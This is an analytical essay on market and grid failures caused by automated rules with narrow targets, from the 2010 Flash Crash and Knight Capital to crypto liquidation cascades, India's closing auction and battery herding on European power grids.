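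Nanex raised this point with a co-author of an academic study of the crash, which described high-frequency traders as providing liquidity to the program. He replied that a trader can provide liquidity by being willing to hold what someone else wants to sell, even when the seller's order was in the book first, but agreed that the wording was confusing. Waiting orders supply liquidity under the usual definition, so a patient seller of 75,000 contracts is a supplier, although someone else still has to end up owning the contracts.

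The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who also had the seller's records, disagree with Nanex on the facts. They found that about half of the program's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. If they are right, the program did take liquidity for much of the sale. The disagreement has not been resolved.

Nanex's founder, Eric Scott Hunsader, also said that the algorithm "definitely takes price into consideration", according to The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May*. This need not contradict the regulators. A program can set the price of every order from the current market and still have no lowest price at which it will stop, so it would keep selling at lower prices as the market fell. Nanex's account would mean that the program traded less aggressively from second to second, but not that it would pause after a 5% fall.

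Nanex blamed high-frequency traders instead. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports Nanex's claim that a sale of $125 million of E-minis at 2:42, followed almost immediately by a sale of more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds, appeared to have set off the fall. Hunsader said that high-frequency firms sold contracts as fast as they could whenever they had accumulated 2,000 or 3,000.

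### Sixteen fast traders

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, could check this using the CFTC's confidential data on every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, usually ended the day with a position of no more than 5% of its trading volume, and stayed close to that position during the day. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200 accounts, Market Makers.

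On an ordinary day that week, the High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of volume. But they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers never more than about 1,500. These holdings were small compared with the selling. Between 2:32 and the pause, investors building up short positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building up long ones bought. A broad group that the researchers call Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference. This group included arbitrageurs, who could sell shares against the E-minis they bought.

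Kirilenko and colleagues then estimated how changes in each group's holdings on the three calm days were related to price changes in the same second and in each of the previous 20 seconds. They tested whether this relationship differed during the crash. They found that it did for the Market Makers, but found no significant change for the High Frequency Traders while prices were falling, although these traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause.

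So there is little sign that the fastest firms panicked or switched strategy. They seem to have kept to their usual rule of holding small positions and selling quickly, in a market where that rule had become more harmful. A simple optimiser would probably behave the same way. But the fall lasted only about 13 minutes, and a real change in strategy could have been too small to detect. The data also cover only orders that traded, so they can't show who withdrew their bids.

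The High Frequency Traders' usual behaviour may have cost other traders money even on calm days. They made about 34% of aggressive sales, meaning sales directly to a waiting bid, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell. By selling just before the price dropped, they left slower traders to sell at the next price down. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published paper puts more weight on the finding that their behaviour didn't change during the crash.

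### When the futures and stock markets came apart

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, propose another reason why a sale the market could have absorbed became a crash. Arbitrageurs normally link the E-mini to SPY and to the shares in the index. When somebody sells E-minis heavily, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the equivalent shares, so buyers in the stock market help absorb the sale. If that link breaks, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market alone.

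The researchers combined the seller's own trading records with snapshots of the order book every 25 milliseconds. They date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and find that arbitrage opportunities persisted until about 2:53:30. At the widest point, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than the price at which SPY was selling. Such a gap would ordinarily attract traders within a fraction of a second.

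In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. The authors call their evidence for this explanation "suggestive". A sharp fall could also have caused the divergence by making arbitrage riskier, and the order of events within a few seconds doesn't show which caused the other.

Aldrich and colleagues found that some connections lasted longer. Until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey still responded to E-mini price changes in Chicago within the usual eight milliseconds or so. After the pause, that response disappeared until about 2:55. They suggest that arbitrageurs had reached their firms' limits on how much they could hold, because they had bought E-minis as prices fell and sold shares against them. A trader could reach such a limit even while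 making money on paper. If this conjecture is correct, limits that protected each firm helped to break the link between markets, much as plants in Spain that disconnected to protect themselves raised the voltage for their neighbours.

Menkveld and Yueshen also estimated that Waddell & Reed lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value, by selling E-minis when they were cheap compared with shares. Most of the loss came after the breakdown, when the program kept selling to meet its target while E-mini prices lagged behind SPY. An implementation shortfall program takes its own price impact into account, which would have been a reason to slow down.

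### Navinder Sarao's orders

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Justice Department accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which is placing orders without intending them to trade in order to mislead others about supply and demand. They alleged that his program typically added orders to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices slightly above the best offer, and moved them with the market so that nobody could buy from them. According to the government, this pushed prices down and contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

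Aldrich and colleagues tested the link with the full E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by an unusual margin, but only at prices well away from the best offer. This pattern fits the description of Sarao's method. Orders at the four prices nearest the market looked fairly balanced.

They then used data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 to test whether such imbalances predicted the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts on offer at the prices Sarao used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause, so it would take about 37,000 such additions to account for the fall. The effect was also statistically significant only when the sample included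 6 May, as would be expected if Sarao was very active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

This is good evidence that spoofing of this size has almost no effect in a normal market. It's weaker evidence about a market that is running out of buyers, because an average over 34 days may not hold in the worst ten minutes. An expert for the CFTC had found that imbalances did affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some trading programs read the distant part of the order book and withdrew because of it. They think it unlikely that the crash depended on Sarao, and say he couldn't have foreseen it in any case.

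### Cause, trigger or contributor

In almost every account of the crash, Waddell & Reed's program played some part. It sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, slightly more than the whole gap of 33,944 between long-term sellers and buyers. This doesn't show that the market would have balanced without the program, because other traders would have behaved differently. But a one-way sale about six times as large as the intermediaries were prepared to hold must have been hard to absorb.

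The selling program was not a sufficient cause of the crash, since it sold even more contracts during the recovery without stopping it. It may not have been necessary either. To explore this, Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with two kinds of trader. Ordinary traders place buy and sell orders at random. High-frequency traders wait for the price to move two steps in the same direction, then trade with every order at the best price and repost their own orders one step further on. The researchers counted any price move of 5% within about a minute, up or down, as a crash.

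| Chance that the next move belongs to an ordinary trader | Crashes in 100 runs, balanced orders | Crashes in 100 runs, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |

The extra selling, which stands for Waddell & Reed's order, made a crash more likely in every row, but the departure of ordinary traders made a much larger difference. The simulated high-frequency rule chases prices so readily that crashes are almost built into it, so the percentages don't indicate the real odds in 2010. In the model, a sale can double the risk of a crash, but that risk also depends on other things.

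It therefore seems safest to call the sale a contributor, and probably an important one. Calling it a trigger is also defensible, though the steep fall began about nine minutes after the sale did. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" but still described the market as going into shock when the sale began. Large sales can also shock a market without a percent-of-volume program. Kyle and Obizhaeva group the sale with earlier ones, including Société Générale's liquidation of a rogue trader's positions in January 2008.

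Even if Nanex is right that the program waited for buyers, what its rule left out matters more for narrow optimisation. The program targeted a share of trading volume, which was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. The two usually rise together, but on 6 May volume soared as the supply of buyers collapsed, and a program that used only volume could not detect the collapse. It counted a purchase by a pension fund that meant to keep a contract the same as one by a high-frequency trader that would resell it within seconds. Its target also left out the total fall in price since 2:32, the cost to Waddell & Reed and the effect on anyone else.

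By the regulators' account, the program received accurate data and did what its user had asked, unlike the bug that ruined Knight Capital in 2012 or the typing mistake at Citigroup in 2022. But people chose the setting and could have chosen a better one. The TRADE's article lists ordinary precautions that seem to have been missing, such as a price limit and staff who watch a large order and step in. It suggests that the user may have been too aggressive for the conditions. A price limit would have left the order unfinished for a while, which would have hurt a company trying to insure its portfolio, but probably less than the sale did.

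### Circuit breakers since 2010

E-mini prices stopped collapsing when the five-second trading pause on 6 May ended, and both the regulators' staff and CME Group credit the pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They noticed that SPY kept falling for about 15 seconds after E-mini trading restarted. They also found that reports of off-exchange trades, which made up nearly a fifth of SPY's volume that day, had been arriving late since 2:42:45 without being marked as late, so the public data mixed old and new prices. The late reports stopped briefly just as the market turned, and from 2:46:18, when the delay reached 90 seconds, they carried a warning flag. Automated traders might have withdrawn because the prices made no sense and returned when prices made sense again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may itself have helped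 the late reports to catch up.

CME Group had asked for uniform price limits, short pauses in all stock markets, an end to stub quotes and clear standards for cancelling absurd trades. US regulators and exchanges adopted some version of each. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares halted for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. One bad trade could trigger a halt, so from 2013 exchanges replaced this rule with the limit up-limit down system. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it halts for five minutes.

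Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. The old rule applied only after a 10% fall in the Dow, which the 2010 crash did not quite reach. Since 2013, the rule has been to halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point on 6 May, so the new rule would have stopped trading before the index fell that far.

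The limits on single shares had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China led to heavy selling as the US market opened. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the shares in the baskets had halted or not yet opened, so dealers could neither value the funds reliably nor hedge their positions. They offered much lower prices or stopped trading. The funds' prices then fell to the edge of their own bands, and trading in the funds halted too.

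One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26% at its worst, while the index was down only about 5%. Trading in some funds halted, reopened at a poor price because few orders had arrived, and soon halted again because the new price band was centred on that price. Each halt protected investors in one security from a sudden move in its price but took no account of other securities whose prices depended on it. The market-wide circuit breaker, which would have stopped all trading at once, was not triggered because the index never fell by 7%.

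The exchanges changed the rules in response. Since late 2017, trading in a halted share has had to wait for an auction on the exchange that lists it. If the orders would produce a price too far from the last one, the exchange extends the halt and widens the acceptable range step by step. This gives buyers more time but keeps people out of the market for longer.

China's market-wide rule worked much worse. Introduced in January 2016, it halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were so close, investors had good reason to rush to sell after the first halt, before the second ended trading for the day. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

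The US version halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group reviewed those halts in 2021 and concluded that they had calmed trading without causing harm. It found no sign that investors had hurried to sell as prices neared the 7% threshold. The group included the exchanges that run the system, and four halts in one month are a small sample. The halts also came during falls driven by real news over hours and days, so they don't show how the breaker would handle another five-minute collapse.

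## Other market losses from rules that had to trade

The program that sold E-minis in 2010 followed an instruction that one company had chosen for a single sale. Some funds, lenders and exchanges instead have standing rules that require them to trade whenever a price moves far enough. These rules are often public, so other traders can predict what those institutions will have to buy or sell.

### Funds that keep a fixed multiple

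A leveraged fund promises its investors a fixed multiple, *L*, of an index's daily return. If *L* is 2, the fund should gain 2% on a day when the index rises 1%. An inverse fund has a negative multiple, often −1, so it gains when the index falls and loses when it rises. To keep its promise, either kind of fund has to start each day with a position worth *L* times its assets, *A*. For an inverse fund, this is a short position.

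Suppose the index returns *r* in a day. The position grows with the index, from *LA* to *LA*(1 + *r*). The fund's assets change by *L* times as much, from *A* to *A*(1 + *Lr*), so the position it needs for the next day is *LA*(1 + *Lr*). It has to trade the difference:

*LA*(1 + *Lr*) − *LA*(1 + *r*) = *A* × *L* × (*L* − 1) × *r*

An inverse fund with assets of $1.9 billion and a multiple of −1 loses $570 million if the index rises 30%. Its assets fall to $1.33 billion while its short position grows to $2.47 billion, so it must buy $1.14 billion of exposure to make the two equal again. The formula gives the same amount (1.9 × (−1) × (−2) × 0.3 = 1.14).

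The factor *L*(*L* − 1) equals 2 both when *L* is −1 and when *L* is 2. Two such funds of the same size therefore make the same trade, although their investors bet in opposite directions. Both buy after a rise and sell after a fall. An ordinary index fund, with *L* = 1, doesn't have to trade.

If the trades are large, they push the index further the way it was already going. The fund has to adjust for the whole day's move, including the part that its own buying causes. If *r*₀ is the rise before the fund trades and each dollar it buys adds *c* to the return, the day's return settles at

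*r* = *r*₀ / (1 − *c* × *A* × *L* × (*L* − 1))

The table applies this to the $1.9 billion fund after an initial rise of 30%. The price effects are invented.

| Extra rise per $100 million bought | Final rise in the index | Fund's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30% | $1.14 billion |
| 1 point | 48% | $1.84 billion |
| 1.5 points | 70% | $2.65 billion |
| 1.8 points | 95% | $3.61 billion |

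With a multiple of −1, the fund loses the same percentage as the index gains. In the third row it loses 70% of its assets, with 30 points from the bet its investors chose and 40 from its own rebalancing. The 40-point loss comes from the narrow target, which fixes the multiple but does not account for the price the fund pays to restore it.

### Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

The VIX is an index of how much the S&P 500 is likely to move over the next month. It is calculated from the prices of options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell at a set price. Several exchange-traded products are designed to return a multiple of the daily return on VIX futures. At the end of 2017, a few of the leveraged and inverse ones together held about $4 billion, according to BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018).

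Share prices had begun to fall after a report of unexpectedly high US wage growth (BIS, *Volatility is back*, 2018). On Monday 5 February the S&P 500 lost about 4% and the VIX rose 20 points, its largest one-day rise since the 1987 crash.

Because the VIX had been rising since the previous trading day, leveraged and inverse products both had to buy futures. They did so shortly before 16:15, when they published the value of their assets. There were signs that other traders knew these purchases were coming and began bidding up the futures at about 15:30. Each increase in price forced the funds to buy more. In one minute, at 16:08, traders exchanged 115,862 contracts, roughly a quarter of the whole market. One inverse product, XIV, lost 84% of its value, and its issuer closed it, as its terms allowed after a one-day loss of 80%.

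The losses spread to shares. Dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds protected themselves by selling E-minis, which put more downward pressure on share prices.

The funds' share of the VIX's rise is harder to determine. BIS compared the rise with model estimates of expected volatility and found that expectations had changed far less than the index. It concluded that trading within the options and futures markets explained most of the spike, and that the funds appeared to be a key factor. *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (Maizels, 2018), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, attributes only "some of the rise" to rebalancing. It also notes that volatility in interest rates and currencies rose much less, which suggests a cause specific to shares. But the part that BIS's model leaves unexplained could include frightened investors paying more for protection, and neither source quantifies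 the funds' share.

Still, this is a fairly clear case of harm from a narrow target. The funds had accurate prices and did what their terms required. Manheim and Garrabrant would call part of the failure adversarial, because other traders knew when the funds would have to buy and exploited it. Later that month ProShares, which ran two of the surviving products, cut one multiple from −1 to −0.5 and the other from 2 to 1.5. This lowered *L*(*L* − 1) from 2 to 0.75 for both funds, so each now has to trade less than half as much for a given move in the index.

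### Selling collateral at any price

Cryptocurrency lenders trade automatically to recover loans before the collateral loses too much value. MakerDAO, a lending system run by programs on the Ethereum network, let people borrow a dollar-linked token called dai against ether, Ethereum's currency. If the ether's value fell below one and a half times the loan, the system auctioned the ether for dai.

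On 12 March 2020, ether lost more than 40% of its value within a day. So many people were trying to use the network that fees soared, and many of the automated bidders that normally competed in the auctions couldn't get their bids through. A few bidders won about $8 million of ether by offering nothing or almost nothing, which left the system with several million dollars of debt that no collateral covered.

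The auction was supposed to recover as much of each loan as possible, but its rule was to sell to the highest bidder before a deadline. That rule works well as long as several people are bidding. The auction had no minimum price and could close ten minutes after the last bid. Both the congestion and the rule were necessary for the loss. MakerDAO first gave bidders more time and later switched to auctions in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys.

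### Closing the winners' positions

Much of the trading in cryptocurrencies is in perpetual futures, which track the price of a coin and never expire. Exchanges let people hold positions many times larger than their collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall in price would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange might automatically sell, or liquidate, the position once the price has fallen 9%. If the price drops so quickly that the sale happens 12% down, the trader loses $1,200, $200 more than the collateral.

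Every perpetual future has a holder on each side, so the missing $200 is part of somebody else's profit. Exchanges keep insurance funds for such losses. When these run out, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders who are in profit. Most of these exchanges rank those traders by percentage profit times leverage and close positions from the top of the list. Chitra estimates that exchanges using this ranking handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

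Both rules are meant to keep the exchange solvent. Liquidation doesn't account for the effect of a forced sale on the price or on other accounts near their own limits. Auto-deleveraging can close a winning position regardless of why the trader holds it, so a trader who was using the position to hedge coins held elsewhere loses that hedge during a crash.

### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, an unscheduled announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese imports set off the largest wave of liquidations so far. Within a few hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026).

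The best evidence comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trades and positions. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that the total value of open positions there fell from $9.8 billion to $6.1 billion within hours. In 12 minutes, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions and used auto-deleveraging repeatedly. Chitra estimates that this took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more in profits from winning traders than the exchange needed to cover its shortfall.

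Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, replayed the episode as 16 rounds and compared Hyperliquid's ranking rule with others. They scored each rule on how far the total it took was from the amount needed and how heavily the burden fell on a few winners. Lower scores were better. Hyperliquid's rule scored $64.9 million, of which $53.8 million came from taking the wrong total. A rule that took the same fraction of profit from every winner, using only information available at the time, scored $3.4 million. The replay kept prices the same under every rule, so it can't show how traders and market makers would have responded to a different one.

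Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, question this way of measuring the harm. An exchange that closes a position at a fair price takes no money from its owner at that moment. They cite an analysis of the same event in which winning traders who had bet on a fall had their positions closed near the bottom of the market, which turned out to be a good time to exit. On that view, many of the winners may have lost little or even gained.

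However, Campbell and colleagues also criticise Hyperliquid's rule for tending to close whole accounts with little regard to their leverage. In their model, partial reductions, starting with the most leveraged accounts, would have left the exchange with a smaller expected shortfall. If the model is right, the ranking was a poor proxy even for the exchange's own safety, quite apart from its side effects on winners.

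### How much did forced sales feed on themselves?

Liquidation can create a feedback loop, in which forced sales lower the price and the lower price forces more sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, measured how strong this loop was on Hyperliquid. The key quantity is the branching ratio:

λ = *k* × *ρ*

Here *k* is the fractional fall in price caused by each dollar of forced sales, and *ρ* is the dollars of further forced sales caused by each unit of fractional fall. Each dollar of forced sales therefore directly causes λ dollars more. An initial *V* dollars of forced sales leads to *V*/(1 − λ) in total, which is twice *V* at λ = 0.5 and grows without limit at λ = 1.

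The crash looks more like one sharp shock than a long chain reaction, because each dollar of forced selling set off less than 20 cents of further sales, and 88% of the forced selling was over within 30 minutes. λ, which measures the further sales per dollar of forced selling, was about 0.03 on the day before the crash, reached 0.195 in the first half hour of the crash and then fell to 0.14.

Hyperliquid's safeguards partly explain the low figure. A backstop fund absorbed 63% of the forced sales without sending them to the order book. In the worst minute, it took $576 million out of $641 million. Exchanges without such a fund should have had a higher λ, but too few of their records are public to check this.

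One of Garcia Seuma's supporting calculations is less convincing because it treats all forced sales in the first half hour as part of the initial shock, including any that earlier sales had triggered. It compares those sales, worth $644 million, with a total of $733 million, a ratio of 1.14, which implies a λ of about 0.12. A third method gave a noticeably higher estimate, but also indicated that the loop was not close to running away. The measurements cover only one exchange, while traders link prices across all of them, and Garcia Seuma acknowledges that the loop could have been stronger across the whole market.

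If λ was between 0.1 and 0.2, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the forced selling on Hyperliquid was a response to earlier forced selling. This part is most clearly due to the liquidation rule's narrow target. The tariff news and the traders' own borrowing explain most of the rest. Binance, the largest exchange, also mismeasured the value of certain collateral by using prices from its own market, which had fallen well below prices on other exchanges. It later paid $283 million in compensation.

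### India's closing auction

On 3 August 2026, India changed how it sets the official closing price of more than 200 shares. The closing price used to be an average over the last half hour of trading. Now ordinary trading in these shares stops at 3:15 p.m., and exchanges collect orders for a 20-minute auction. They then choose the price at which the most shares can change hands, according to Business Today's *Explained*. That price also settles futures and options, which keep trading until 3:40.

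An auction that sets its price to maximise the number of shares traded also has a narrow target. Suppose a share last traded at 100 rupees, and buyers have bid for 50 shares at 99.8 and another 500 at 97. Someone then places an order to sell 400 shares at whatever price the auction sets. The exchange could match only 50 shares at 99.8 but all 400 at 97, so the price falls by 3%. One more bid for 400 shares at 99.5 would have limited the fall to 0.5%.

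In the first two sessions, the Nifty 50 index closed about 0.8% and 0.6% away from its level at 3:15, while index futures barely moved. Shetty and Modak report in *India's biggest stock market reform endures a rocky first week of trading* that many of the fast-trading firms that normally supply liquidity had stayed away or cut back.

The swings grew larger on days when options expired. During the monthly expiry in late August, the provisional closing level of the Sensex, an index of large companies on the Bombay exchange BSE, fell by about 2,200 points before recovering. One option rose from 1.70 rupees to 68.55, according to Financial Express' *Sharp swings in closing auction keep traders on edge*. A week later the provisional level lost 2,137 points, or 2.8%, in two minutes. Orders in the auction must be within 3% of a reference price, so this was close to the largest fall the rules allow.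 The index regained most of the loss and closed 0.55% below the previous day's close.

A research head quoted in Financial Express' *Sensex swings 4,000 points in 2 minutes* blamed a large sell order without a price limit that hit an almost empty order book. The auction did have few orders, handling on average about half a percent of BSE's daily share trading. But he also said that orders without a price limit are allowed only from 3:20, and the reported fall ran from 3:18 to 3:20, so his explanation works only if most of the drop came right at the end.

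Lai's *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (2026) reports that the head of the National Stock Exchange, India's largest, blamed trading algorithms and said traders should retrain them instead of asking the regulator, SEBI, to change the auction. The available evidence points more to missing traders than to any particular program, though programs designed around the old half-hour average could well have behaved badly in the new system. Nobody has published order records that would settle the question. Manipulation may also have played a part. VCCircle's *SEBI sees no manipulation in stock closing auction, chief says* (2026) reports that SEBI's chief said in August that the regulator had seen none, but within weeks SEBI had barred two firms in an interim order over alleged manipulation of the auction.

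The clearest problem is that large payouts depend on the result of a thin auction. In October, *Taming Final Bell* (Venugopal, 2026) discussed SEBI's decoupling of derivatives settlement from the auction. Decoupling would leave the auction just as thin but make its swings less costly for options traders.

### Citigroup: a mistaken order, carried out as designed

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader didn't notice because a data feed was down and the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field that the trader checked therefore showed −58 million, the expected number.

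A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could override. Other limits blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm that spreads an order over the day to get close to the average market price. The FCA says the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected. Further controls suspended most of the orders while they were running. The trader found the mistake and cancelled everything 14 minutes after the order went in, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

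An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says the sales coincided with this fall but does not attribute all of it to them. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK's bank regulator, calls the typing mistake the immediate cause but puts much of the blame on weak controls. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of a basket of shares, which traders could not override, but its London desk had no such limit. Citigroup had also tested its systems one at a time, without ever following an order through all of them.

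With the correct number in the correct field, the same algorithm would have sold $58 million of shares, probably without anyone noticing. This suggests that the loss was due to human error, to which a false reading contributed. The algorithm's slow schedule limited the damage, since less than 1% of the $189 billion reached the market. A narrow target explains only a small part of the loss. The algorithm kept selling as prices fell, and the control meant to stop this allowed each share to move 15% before suspending sales. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the sales.

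### Knight Capital: a program that lost count

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of faulty software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

The code split customers' orders into smaller ones, counted the shares bought or sold, and stopped once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the system and didn't retest the code. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the signal that had once switched on the old code. A technician failed to install the new software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

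When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server began running the old code. It sent small orders continuously, because it no longer counted those that had gone through. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running the old code too.

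The program was a controller that could no longer measure its progress. It had the number of shares each customer wanted, but it had lost the running count it needed in order to stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the program never received that information. The failure was a bug and had very little to do with the target. With a working count, the program would have completed the 212 orders and stopped.

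The unwanted shares piled up in a Knight account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not automatically stop new orders. An automatic stop would have cut the loss even before anyone found the faulty server. Senior staff could see the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits.

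## Simulations and experiments with simple optimisers

Researchers can run a simulated market or power grid hundreds of times while changing the number of machines, the information they receive or their target. Most of the programs in these studies work as designed and receive accurate readings, so the effect of a target is easier to isolate than in a real accident.

### Batteries that follow the same price

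Electricity supply and demand have to match at every moment. European grid operators charge or pay each energy company an "imbalance price" for any difference between its schedule and what it actually supplies or uses. In Belgium and the Netherlands, operators publish this price in near real time, so a company can depart from its schedule on purpose when that helps the grid. TenneT, the Dutch operator, calls this passive balancing on its *balancing markets* page. For example, if the grid is short of power and the price is high, a battery owner can earn money by discharging.

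*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen in Belgium as more batteries did this. Each simulated battery discharges at full power when the latest price is above an upper threshold, charges at full power when the price is below a lower one, and otherwise does nothing. The researchers set the thresholds from 2022 prices, with different values for cautious and bold owners, and then ran the batteries on 2023 data.

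In each simulated minute, the grid operator buys the cheapest reserves that cover the imbalance and calculates a price. The batteries receive this price two minutes later, and their response changes the imbalance that the operator has to cover next.

An invented example shows why the delay matters. Suppose the grid is short by a steady 100 MW. Batteries respond to the imbalance two minutes earlier, discharging if the grid was short by more than 25 MW and charging if it had a surplus of more than 25 MW. The table shows the resulting imbalance, with shortages as negative numbers.

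| Minutes | With 60 MW of batteries | With 300 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | −100 MW | −100 MW |
| 2–3 | −40 MW | +200 MW |
| 4–5 | −40 MW | −400 MW |
| 6–7 | −40 MW | +200 MW |
| 8–9 | −40 MW | −400 MW |

The smaller group covers 60 MW of the shortage and stays there. The larger group turns the shortage into a surplus, then responds to the surplus by charging, which makes the shortage four times as large as it was at the start. Averaged over minutes 2 to 9, the grid with 300 MW of batteries is still short by 100 MW, as if the batteries weren't there. (Belgian prices depend on the average imbalance since the start of each 15-minute period, so real swings would be less regular.)

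In the Belgian simulation, 200 MW of batteries cut the cost of balancing the grid by about 12.5%. Above 200 MW the cost rose, and from 450 MW it was higher than without the batteries, because the operator had to buy reserves to cancel out their overshoots. Owners still made a profit at 450 MW, although they earned much less per megawatt than when there were only a few batteries.

Battery owners could still profit, partly because companies settle their imbalances over 15 minutes, and swings within that period largely cancel out. As the researchers added batteries, the one-minute imbalances grew while the 15-minute averages barely changed. The settlement price therefore didn't properly reflect the short-term imbalances the batteries caused, and no single owner had much reason to stop.

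The on-off rule ignores both the effect of the battery's own power on the price and the other batteries responding to the same signal. A more sophisticated owner would account for both and hold back. Bruninx and colleagues also tested a price formula that gives less weight to small purchases of expensive reserves. It produced the lowest costs of three formulas from 300 MW upwards, but costs followed the same general pattern. The researchers suggest that operators could penalise batteries that contribute to large overshoots.

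The 450 MW figure does not predict when Belgium will have a problem, because the simulated operator adjusts its fastest reserves once a minute, while the real one does so every four seconds, and the model leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries. *Agent-Based Analysis of the Impact of Near Real-Time Data and Smart Balancing* (2025), a simulation based on German data, also found that passive balancing reduced the cost of reserves but made the grid's frequency more variable. The effect on frequency was worse when operators published data late or in coarse steps. Operators could therefore reduce part of the problem by publishing data sooner and in finer steps, without changing anybody's target.

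### Oscillations on the Dutch grid

Similar swings have appeared on the real grid in the Netherlands. Van Rooij (2025), in *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, studied Zonneplan, a company that operates home batteries for their owners, and attributes the swings to many batteries suddenly using passive balancing at the same time. The grid now often swings between shortage and surplus within a single 15-minute period. When this happens, the grid operator, TenneT, applies two prices instead of one, and companies learn one of them only after the period has ended, so following the published price becomes risky.

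Withthegrid, an energy technology company, reports that such periods rose from 17% of hours in 2024 to 27% in 2025. It says TenneT attributes the rise to solar plants, wind farms and batteries all responding to the same price, and to closer integration with a European platform for sharing balancing energy. The Dutch figures don't show how much each contributed. In their simulation, Bruninx and colleagues could add batteries and leave everything else unchanged, which is its main advantage over the Dutch evidence.

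TenneT has responded by trying to make its market for automatic reserves more attractive to batteries. Batteries in that market follow TenneT's set-points instead of reacting to published data, which, according to TenneT's *balance delta* page, unavoidably arrive a few minutes late. Spain similarly decided to send voltage set-points to solar plants. Zonneplan's income from passive balancing had been falling since August 2024, mainly because charging had become more expensive. Van Rooij estimated that a simple strategy of bidding into the reserve market would have earned more throughout the 15 months studied.

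Banning passive balancing would probably be less effective. In a report for the Swedish energy research body Energiforsk, Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) find that companies respond to imbalance prices even where the law prohibits it. They also note that passive balancing brings in cheap equipment that cannot join the reserve markets. The Belgian simulation supports this second point, since the first 200 MW of batteries saved money.

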